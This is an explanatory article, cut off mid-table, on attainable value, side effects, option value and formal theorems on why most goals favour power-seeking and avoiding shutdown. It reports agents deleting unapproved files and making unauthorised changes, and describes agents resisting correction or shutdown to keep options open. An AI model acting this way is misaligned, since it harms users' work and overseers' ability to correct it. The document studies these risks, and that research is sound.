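# How pursuing one reward changes an agent's ability to pursue others

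## What does it mean for one goal to help or hinder another?

An agent that pursues one goal usually changes how well it could pursue others. Someone who goes hiking cannot reach the airport as quickly, and an hour spent reading cannot be spent on woodworking. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give both examples in *Conservative Agency* and ask whether the everyday intuition behind them also holds in formal models of decision-making. The effect can also be favourable, as when money saved for a holiday could instead pay for a new roof.

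Most of the formal work on this subject comes from AI safety research and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, gathers several of the main results and describes their common theme as how pursuing one goal affects the ability to pursue others. A "goal" here is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and the word doesn't imply that the agent desires anything.

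### Decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has states, which are complete descriptions of the situation at one moment, and actions, which are the things the agent can do. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

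Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a given state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy from there. The Q-value of an action in that state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and then acts as well as possible.

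Many models also include a "do nothing" action, often called a no-op. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

### Attainable value

The attainable value of a goal from a given state is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect for that goal by following the best possible policy from that state. Papers call it optimal value or attainable utility. It depends on what the agent could do, even if the agent never does it. A robot that nobody asks to water the plants still has an attainable value for watering them, and that value falls if the robot loses the watering can.

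Write $V_B(s)$ for the attainable value of goal B from state $s$. Suppose the agent spends $t$ steps pursuing a different goal, A, and ends in state $s_t^A$, whereas some default course of events would have led to state $s_t^0$. The effect of pursuing A on B is the difference

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}[V_B(s_t^A)] - \mathbb{E}[V_B(s_t^0)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events. If the difference is positive, pursuing A has helped B, and if it is negative, A has hindered B. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, use a difference of this form, averaged over many possible goals. One can also keep the goals separate and list a figure for each, which gives what *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls an attainable-utility profile.

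A and B don't have to resemble each other to meet this definition. One reward function might be for delivering boxes and the other for watering plants, with no term in common. They are still linked because the same robot has to earn both rewards with one battery, in one building, in the hours available. The link comes from the transition rule the two goals share, so comparing the reward formulas will not reveal it.

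### A robot and a later job

Suppose a robot may later receive job B, which gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) models later tasks this way. The attainable value of job B is then the discount factor raised to the power of the number of steps the robot needs to finish it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and six steps left, that is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

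Now the robot spends four steps on job A. The table compares some possible outcomes for job B with what would have happened if the robot had stood still for those four steps.

| Result of pursuing A | Steps B now needs | Attainable value of B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stands still (comparison case) | 6 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Robot ends up holding a useful tool | 3 | 0.73 | +0.20 |
| Robot ends up two steps further away | 8 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
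| Robot breaks the object that B needs | impossible | 0 | −0.53 |

These figures are right only if the tool is some way off. In the example it is four steps away, so fetching it just for B would take seven steps in total instead of six, and the tool helps only because pursuing A happened to lead the robot to it. If the tool were one step away, the best plan for B would be to fetch it first and finish in four steps in total. The attainable value would then have been 0.66 before the robot moved, because attainable value already counts every shortcut within reach.

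Walking two steps too far and breaking the object both hinder B, but the robot can reverse only the walk. Turner proves a limit on how much a reversible move can matter. Suppose the agent can certainly get from one state to another within k steps, and certainly get back within k steps. Then for any goal that gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). This is because the agent can always return, and at worst it receives no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, no attainable value can exceed 10. A move that takes one step to make and one to undo can change attainable value by at most 1, and a move that takes six steps each way can change it by at most 4.7. An irreversible move can change it by the full 10. The limit also loosens as the way back gets longer, so it guarantees little if the repair takes a thousand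 steps.

Actions also differ in how many goals they affect. In Turner and colleagues' running example, a factory, a broken vase interferes with goals that involve the vase. Spilled paint affects the many goals that need a clean floor, and damage to a machine affects every kind of widget the machine can make. A charged battery or the key to a locked door helps with nearly any later job. One definition of an agent's power is the average value it can attain across a distribution of goals.

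### The choice of baseline

Whether A helps or hinders B can depend on the baseline, which is the course of events we compare the result with. We could compare it with how things were at the start, or with how things would have been if the robot had done nothing. These baselines were the same in the robot example because nothing changed unless the robot acted, but they differ in a world that changes by itself.

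In one of the test environments of Krakovna and colleagues, an object on a conveyor belt breaks when it reaches the end unless someone takes it off. Suppose goal B needs that object. At the start, the robot could pick it up and finish B in six steps, for an attainable value of 0.53. Instead it pursues A, which involves moving the object to a distant shelf, and B now needs eight steps. B's attainable value is now 0.43, which is 0.10 lower than at the start but 0.43 higher than if the robot had done nothing and let the object break. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how B's prospects have changed over time, while the second isolates the robot's contribution.

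Inaction is the natural baseline for questions about what an agent caused. Krakovna and colleagues say their baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor useful. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway do not count against the agent.

Doing nothing is hard to define outside a toy model. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping may be far from passive. Doing nothing can also be defined as the system never having been switched on, which can give a different answer. Methods that penalise an agent for changing its attainable values, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP), depend heavily on which definition is used.

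### Three routes from one goal to another

In all the examples so far, pursuing A changed the state of the world, such as when a tool changed hands or an object broke. The formula for Δ captures this kind of effect directly.

Training on A can also change the agent. Attainable value is a maximum over all possible policies, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A robot that has forgotten how to use a mop has the same attainable value for mopping as before, even though it now mops badly. To detect such changes, we can measure the reward the agent's actual policy earns on B, or the time the agent needs to learn a good policy for B. Researchers call the effect of learning one task on another "transfer." Amodei and colleagues point out that a painting robot and a cleaning robot both have reason not to knock over furniture, so part of what one learns may help the other. Training on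 A can also hurt performance on B by overwriting a skill that B needs.

Other people also have goals and attainable values, and an action that increases an agent's options can reduce theirs. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for keeping later tasks possible, in a room where someone is eating. Once the food is eaten, no later task can involve it, so the agent has an incentive to take it away. Doing so raises the agent's attainable value for tasks involving food and lowers the diner's. Turner and colleagues raise a more serious version of this conflict, in which an agent keeps its options open by preventing people from correcting it.

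One action can work through all of these routes at once, helping through some and hindering through others. A claim that A "helps" B is incomplete unless it specifies whose ability has changed and in which of these senses.

### Why the question arose in AI safety

The practical worry was about rewards that leave something out. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Breaking the vase doesn't change the reward, so if the direct path is even slightly quicker, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room contains too many things a robot might damage for anyone to list them all.

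A side effect is a change to the world that is not needed to earn the assigned reward and does not affect it. An irreversible change is not necessarily a side effect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette but does not have to break a vase to cross a room. Not all side effects are bad, and Turner and colleagues suggest defining a negative one as a change that reduces the potential value for the true goal, which the designers would endorse but may not have managed to write down. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. That presumption seems fair for a tidy office but weaker for a place whose occupants would like it changed.

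Designers rarely get a reward function right at the first attempt, so Turner and colleagues treat specification as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers correct what went wrong, and the agent optimises the new version. Going to the wrong place wastes only one round, but if the agent breaks expensive equipment, even the best policy for the corrected reward can no longer achieve much. Success over the whole game therefore depends on how much of the true goal's attainable value remains after the early mistakes.

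This problem now arises in everyday work, because language-model agents send emails and edit files on people's behalf. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks and compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorised. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of them came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two messages fitted the description. In these tasks, any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. When the ambiguous tasks were excluded, 4.1% of successful runs contained unauthorised changes. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm, so it cannot show how much attainable value anyone lost.

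Some cases are plainly harmful. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal OpenAI case in which a user approved deleting three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, picked three others without asking and force-deleted coding workspaces, possibly destroying work not saved elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model went beyond users' intent in coding tests more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI found the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

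Developers' written rules now make the same distinction between reversible and irreversible changes. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

It is harder to establish how often damage can be undone in practice. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took the user substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to post about serious losses than minor ones, so permanent loss is probably less common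 among all such mistakes.

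## What is it worth to keep options open for a goal not yet known?

If we know which goal comes next, we can judge a move by how much it changes the value we can attain for that goal. But often we have to act before we know. For example, a planner may have to decide what to do with a piece of land before anyone can tell what people will want from it. Economists studied such choices decades before AI researchers did, and their formula has the same form as the one AI researchers now use for power.

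### Paying for flexibility

*On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962) was an early attempt to formally express a present preference for flexibility in future preferences, as Koopmans describes it in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. In the discussion at that meeting, Koopmans gave the example of a planner who builds machinery suited to many kinds of production, although more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner already knew what the economy would be producing. The planner makes this sacrifice to "leave open more doors in the future". Koopmans thought the idea was difficult to formalise and said that the 1962 attempt had not got very far.

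### A choice that nobody can undo

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made progress by studying a single irreversible decision. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents a simple version. The owner of a tract of wild land decides whether to develop it now. If the land is still wild in a second period, the owner decides again. Development is permanent, and the future benefits of developing the land or leaving it wild depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether a wild plant there turns out to be valuable.

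Write W(θ) for the second-period benefit if the land is wild and D(θ) for the benefit if it is developed. Suppose the owner leaves the land wild for now. An owner who learns θ before the second decision can pick the better use in each case. An owner who learns nothing has to pick the use that is better on average. The difference between the two expected benefits is the option value:

$$OV = \mathbb{E}[\max(W(\theta), D(\theta))] - \max(\mathbb{E}[W(\theta)], \mathbb{E}[D(\theta)])$$

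Option value cannot be negative, because an owner who learns θ can ignore it and choose as before. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. An owner who cares only about average benefits should therefore still count it.

If the owner develops at once, the land stays developed whatever anyone later learns about θ, so the prospect of learning adds value only to leaving the land wild. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will overlook this added value and develop too readily. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake.

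Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild perennial relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. In their partly hypothetical example, they assume a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat brings any benefit, and a benefit of $6.82 billion in the best case. The expected future benefit is then $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. Despite this gap, the option value is $0.33 billion. The owner should leave the land wild unless developing it now brings at least that much more in immediate benefits.

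A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting. If the immediate advantage of development were $0.5 billion, the owner should develop, and the research would come too late to affect the decision. The formula would still give an option value of $0.33 billion, because it assumes that the land stays wild. Fisher and Hanemann therefore describe option value as the value of information if the owner preserves the land.

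Economists have disagreed about how this quantity relates to option value in business investment, where a firm can postpone building a factory until it knows more about prices. Fisher argued that the two are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines the environmental measure as the value of learning if the owner preserves, and the investment measure as the net value of preserving when learning is possible. The maize figures support Traeger's distinction. If developing now has an immediate advantage of $0.2 billion, the environmental measure is still $0.33 billion, but the chance to wait and learn improves the owner's best plan by only $0.13 billion. If the advantage is $0.5 billion, that chance is worth nothing. Fisher found the two measures equal because he canceled terms that cancel only if the owner would wait even without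 the prospect of learning.

The argument for waiting also relies on two assumptions. First, Fisher and Hanemann assume that the owner learns just as much whether or not the land is developed, which is reasonable if laboratory research reveals the plant's value. If people could learn only by developing part of the land, early development would produce useful information. Second, Fisher and Hanemann treat development as all or nothing. When an owner can develop any fraction of the land and benefits are not proportional to that fraction, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour developing less.

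### Menus and unknown tastes

In the land example, the uncertainty is about the facts. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, returned to Koopmans's problem, in which people are uncertain about what they will want. Kreps considered someone who first chooses a menu and later one item from it. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.

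Kreps allows a combination of two menus to be strictly better than either one, as it can be for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. Someone who already knew could value a menu by its best item alone, so combining two menus would never beat the better of the two. Suppose instead that a diner is equally likely to be in one of two moods tomorrow. In one mood pasta is worth 10 and curry 4, and in the other pasta is worth 3 and curry 9. A restaurant that serves only pasta is worth 6.5 on average, and so is one that serves only curry. A restaurant that serves both is worth 9.5 on average, because the diner gets a dish worth 10 in one mood and 9 in the other.

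Kreps proved that a person with a preference for flexibility chooses menus as if they were making this calculation. The value of a menu M is

$$V(M) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of taste $s$ and $u_s(x)$ is the worth of item $x$ to someone with that taste. For a finite set of items and a consistent ranking of menus, the theorem needs one further condition: if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they must also add nothing after the menu has grown. The words "as if" matter here. A taste that is twice as likely and half as strong produces the same ranking of menus, so we cannot work out the probabilities from the person's choices.

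Kreps's diner chooses only twice. Krishna and Sadowski, in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend the approach to decisions that continue over time, such as how much to save. Their formulas are Bellman equations, which define the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of equation to compute attainable value.

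### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to agents in a Markov decision process. They start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they measure power as the value an agent can attain, averaged over a distribution of goals.

The result has the same form as Kreps's formula. Each policy the agent could follow from state $s$ produces a pattern of future visits to states, with later visits discounted. The set of available patterns, $F(s)$, corresponds to the menu, and each reward function $R$ corresponds to a taste. Since the attainable value of a goal is the reward from the best available pattern, the average over a goal distribution $D$ is

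$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}[V_R(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\max_{f \in F(s)} f \cdot R\right]$$

where $f \cdot R$ is the total discounted reward that pattern $f$ earns under goal $R$.

Two corrections turn this average into power. The total includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer do anything about, so Turner and colleagues subtract it. The total also grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, simply because more future steps count. They therefore multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this turns a total into a weighted average reward per step. The definition is

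$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}[V_R(s) - R(s)]$$

In their small example, each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One state is a dead end. The agent stays there and receives the same reward at every step, so its power there is 1/2, the average of one draw. From another state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It chooses the state with the higher reward, so its power in this state is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

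In a third kind of state, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbour, but it has to come back after one step. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. The table gives the results for two discount factors.

| The agent's situation | Average attainable value, γ = 0.9 | Average attainable value, γ = 0.99 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.50 |
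| Can stay, or visit a neighbour every other step | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.58 to 0.59 |
| Can stay in either of two states | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.67 |

The uncorrected averages rise about tenfold when the discount factor changes, although the agent's choices are the same. Power hardly moves.

The example also shows that power is closely related to Arrow and Fisher's option value. Every state has an expected reward of 1/2, so if the agent had to commit to a path before learning its goal, every path would be worth 1/2 per step. A second state would then add nothing. An agent that learns its goal first can expect 2/3 per step, so the option value of the second state is 1/6. Turner and colleagues' definition of power assumes that the agent learns its goal before it acts. An agent that had to act for a while before learning its goal could achieve no more than one that knew it from the start, and would usually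 achieve less.

Power also depends on the goal distribution. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. The figure of 1/2 comes from drawing rewards for all states from the same distribution.

### How much is one more option worth?

The figures 1/2 and 2/3 are the start of a series. Suppose an agent can reach any of n outcomes equally easily and stay there, and the rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best of the n rewards is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected best reward is therefore

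$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This gives 0.5 for one outcome, 0.67 for two, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A second outcome adds 0.17, but a 101st adds only about 0.0001. On these assumptions, an agent with two available outcomes loses a quarter of its power when one disappears, while an agent with many loses almost nothing.

The diminishing return comes from the assumption that most outcomes are fairly good for most goals. Suppose instead that there are a hundred outcomes and each goal gives a reward of 1 for exactly one of them and 0 for the rest. If every outcome is equally likely to be the one required, an agent that can reach n of them has an expected reward of n/100, so the hundredth option adds as much as the second. Spare parts work this way when a machine needs one particular bearing and none of the other 99 in the store will fit. At the other extreme, if all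 the outcomes always have equal rewards, being able to reach a hundred of them is no better than being able to reach one.

An option is also worth little to an agent that doesn't know how to use it. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment where going left leads to a choice between two final outcomes and going right leads to a choice among three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number, and every other action leads to the third. An agent that knows everything has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can reach only one outcome on the right, so its power there is 1/2, and going left keeps more of its options open.

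To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues define a second version of power, which averages the reward from the best policy the agent knows for each goal. At the starting point, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the five outcomes has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. An agent can thus gain this kind of power by learning, even if nothing around it changes.

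### Why reversible moves cost little

The land example depends on development being permanent. If the owner could restore the wild land at no cost, developing it now would leave both uses available later, so the prospect of learning more would give the owner no reason to prefer either choice.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives a short proof that a reversible move can change attainable value by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that an agent in state s can reach state s′ with certainty in k steps, and it covers any goal R whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.

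1. From s, the agent can go to s′ and then follow the best policy for R. It earns at least 0 on the way, and everything after its arrival counts γᵏ times as much. So V_R(s) is at least γᵏV_R(s′).
2. It follows that V_R(s′) − V_R(s) is at most (1 − γᵏ)V_R(s′).
3. No attainable value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). The difference is therefore at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).
4. If the agent can also get from s′ to s in k steps, the same argument limits the difference in the other direction. If one journey takes longer, k is the larger number of steps.

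With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps each way, the limit is about 9.6, when attainable value is at most 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, it is about 10 out of 1,000. The more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the smaller the share of attainable value that a ten-step detour can affect.

The proof holds for every goal with rewards in that range, so the designers don't need to know the true goal to apply it. If an agent can always return to its starting state quickly, it cannot have reduced the true goal's attainable value by much. But as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, many tasks require some irreversible change, so returning to the exact starting state is often impossible.

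The limit also depends on the agent being certain to get back. If it succeeds with only 90% probability and might otherwise end up with nothing, Step 1 guarantees only 0.9γᵏ of the other state's value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps, the limit almost doubles, from 9.6 to 18.6 out of 100.

The limit applies to each goal, so it also applies to averages over goals. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

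### Power and empowerment

Empowerment is another measure of an agent's options, and it doesn't refer to goals. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani define it as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations n steps later. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, so empowerment is high when the agent's actions largely determine what it will observe. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Measured in bits, that is 0 for a dead end, 1 for two states and 6.6 for a hundred.

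Both measures are therefore lower at the dead end than at the state with two choices, but they grow differently as options are added. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of reachable states doubles, without limit. Power with uniform rewards cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 0.99 with a hundred outcomes.

Power and empowerment can also differ on which state leaves an agent better off. Turner and colleagues describe a case roughly like this. An agent visits one of two places at noon and one of two places in the evening. In one town, its choice at noon fixes where it will be in the evening, while in a second town it can choose each place freely. Both towns have two reachable places at each time, so empowerment is the same in both. But in the second town the agent can combine the best noon visit with the best evening visit. If rewards are independent and uniform and there is no discounting,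 it can expect a total of about 1.33 there, compared with 1.23 in the first town. Power reflects this difference because it depends on whole paths through time.

Empowerment also requires choosing how many steps to look ahead. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether that number is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the number grows. Power uses the discount factor instead and converges as that factor approaches 1. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could perhaps be adjusted to cover their examples, for instance by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states.

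Empowerment has a practical advantage because it doesn't require choosing a goal distribution. However, it counts all distinguishable states equally, whether or not they matter to any goal. A robot that can open any of a hundred empty cupboards has 6.6 bits of empowerment, but if all its possible goals involve making tea, the hundred cupboards give it no more power than one would.

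## Do most goals call for the same power?

The power of a situation is an average over goals, and a few goals can raise that average a lot. The move that leads to the most power may therefore not be the best move for most goals. Whether most goals favour gaining power is a separate question, which people were asking before anyone had defined power as an average.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would take many of the same intermediate steps. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that certain aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Survival is on the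 list because a robot cannot fetch coffee, or do almost any other job, after someone destroys it. Later writers have treated most of these aims as forms of power.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that the thesis combines two claims, that having power would help with most goals and that agents with most goals will pursue it. Only the second claim predicts what an agent will do, and it doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and will probably fail.

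### Counting goals by rearranging rewards

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. In the paper that defines power, Turner and colleagues start from one reward function and consider its rearrangements, which keep the same rewards but change which states get them. If a goal gives 1 for being in the kitchen and 0 for being in the garden, its rearrangement gives 1 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen. They say that "most" goals favour one action over another if, whichever goal we start from, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

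The paper's main example is an eight-state map that combines the dead end with the two pairs of states from the power comparison. From the starting point, the agent can go left, go right or enter the dead end, and it can never return. Each side has a hallway that leads to an upper and a lower room. On the right the agent can stay in either room, but on the left it can spend only one step at a time in the upper room.

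The agent can do anything on the right that it can do on the left, with the right-hand states in place of the left-hand ones. The patterns of future visits available on the right, which Turner and colleagues call visit distributions, therefore include a copy of those available on the left, plus others in which the agent settles in the upper room.

Now take any goal for which going left is strictly better than going right, and swap the reward of each left-hand state with that of its right-hand counterpart. Write $L$ and $R$ for the most the agent can collect by going left or right under the original goal, and $L'$ and $R'$ for the same amounts after the swap. Then

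$$R' \ge L > R \ge L'$$

$R'$ is at least $L$ because, after the swap, the right side offers every pattern of rewards that the left side offered before. $L'$ is at most $R$ because the left side now offers only some of the patterns that the right side offered before. The original goal favours left, so $L > R$, and going right is therefore strictly better under the swapped goal. Since every goal that favours left has its own partner that favours right, the goals that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

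More goals can favour right than left, because some goals that favour right have no partner that favours left. There are 28 goals that give a reward of 1 in two of the eight states and 0 in the others, and all are rearrangements of one another. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is best for 10 of them, going left for 8 and the dead end for 7, while left and right tie for the remaining 3. One of the goals without a partner rewards both upper rooms, and it favours right because the agent can stay only in the upper room on the right. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large majority, or even a strict one. If each goal rewards just one state, three goals favour left and three favour right.

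The proof works for every discount factor, but it requires one region to contain an exact copy of the other's options, and the agent to have no other way into either region. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetry is hard to find, so they prove a second result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards along the way make no difference to these agents, so only the states or cycles where they could end up have to match. If an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, then for each of those states, most goals make it best to end up somewhere else.

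A permanent shutdown is one such state. In a Pac-Man position that Turner and colleagues describe, a ghost on the left would end the game at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most of the goals counted therefore favor avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

The action that most goals favour does not always give the agent the most power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a large reward under one goal can outweigh smaller losses under several others. Suppose there are three equally likely goals. One road lets the agent collect a reward of 5 under any of them, and a second lets it collect 4, 4 or 10, depending on the goal. The second road gives more power, with an average of 6, but two of the three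 goals favour the first.

### Agents that don't act optimally

Few real agents follow an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require one. The result covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some rearrangement of the setting turns every choice of A into a choice of B. If n rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

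In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the 10 in only two of them, so a reward maximiser would survive in the other four. An agent that picks an outcome at random is also more likely to survive than to die. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

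An agent also has to be capable enough for the setting to affect what it does. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room that is hard to leave. The learning algorithm DQN never finds the way out, so changing the rewards for keys and swords can't make it look for treasure in other rooms. Go-Explore explores better and can find those rooms, so different rewards can lead it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms to become more retargetable as they improve.

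The tendency to survive also depends on choosing moves by their final outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that considers only the reward attached to each move will choose one of the four fatal moves under most reward settings.

Both papers count rearrangements of every possible goal, but training makes some goals much more likely than others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the same behaviour was optimal for both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

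Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down, which gives a single reward, or do something else. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so we can rearrange those rewards freely.

Suppose shutdown is best under some goal, and the agent can return to another state often enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than one. The reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for that state, or the agent would do better by visiting the state repeatedly. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer best. With n such states, for every goal that makes shutdown best, there are at least n that make avoiding shutdown best. That is a share of at least n/(n + 1), or 90% if there are nine such states.

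Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit. The agent must also give enough weight to the future, and no reward can be negative. The last condition matters because if every further step gave a negative reward, the agent would have a reason to stop. Shutdown is also at a disadvantage because it gives its reward only once, whereas the dead end in Turner and colleagues' map gives its reward at every step.

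Turner later expressed doubts about how the original theorems treat goals. In the online post *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, which introduced the paper of that name, Turner wrote that the earlier paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the thing a trained agent optimises. Reward changes a network during training, but the network doesn't necessarily end up pursuing reward, as Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote. Turner thought the retargetability paper made the same mistake to a lesser degree, but still described its results as informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan leads to.

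### Ranking situations without knowing the goal

The theorems for decision processes assume that an agent collects discounted rewards step by step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), the agent instead moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has a random goal that assigns a value to each outcome, and it chooses the lottery with the highest expected value. Tarsney assumes only that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a goal is, that every range of values has some chance of occurring, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

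In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. For some goals the extra lotteries make no difference and the agent picks between the sets at random, while for others the extra lotteries are an improvement. Survival is roughly such a case, because a living agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information is another, since an agent can ignore it.

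If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent will choose it with probability 1. The agent can improve on whatever lottery it would have picked from the smaller set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction.

These are also the best cases for an agent's other goals. Moving from one set of lotteries to a larger set that contains it doesn't lower the attainable value of any goal. If the larger set also extends further in every direction, the attainable value rises for every goal except one that assigns the same value to all outcomes.

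But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. To cover them, Tarsney relabels outcomes in the same way that Turner and colleagues rearrange rewards. A situation then gives more power if it offers a relabelled copy of another situation's lotteries and something more. A random agent is at least as likely to choose such a situation, but not always more likely. Suppose an agent can accept a fixed lottery or choose from a menu of two others:

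| | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Chance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Menu, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Menu, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

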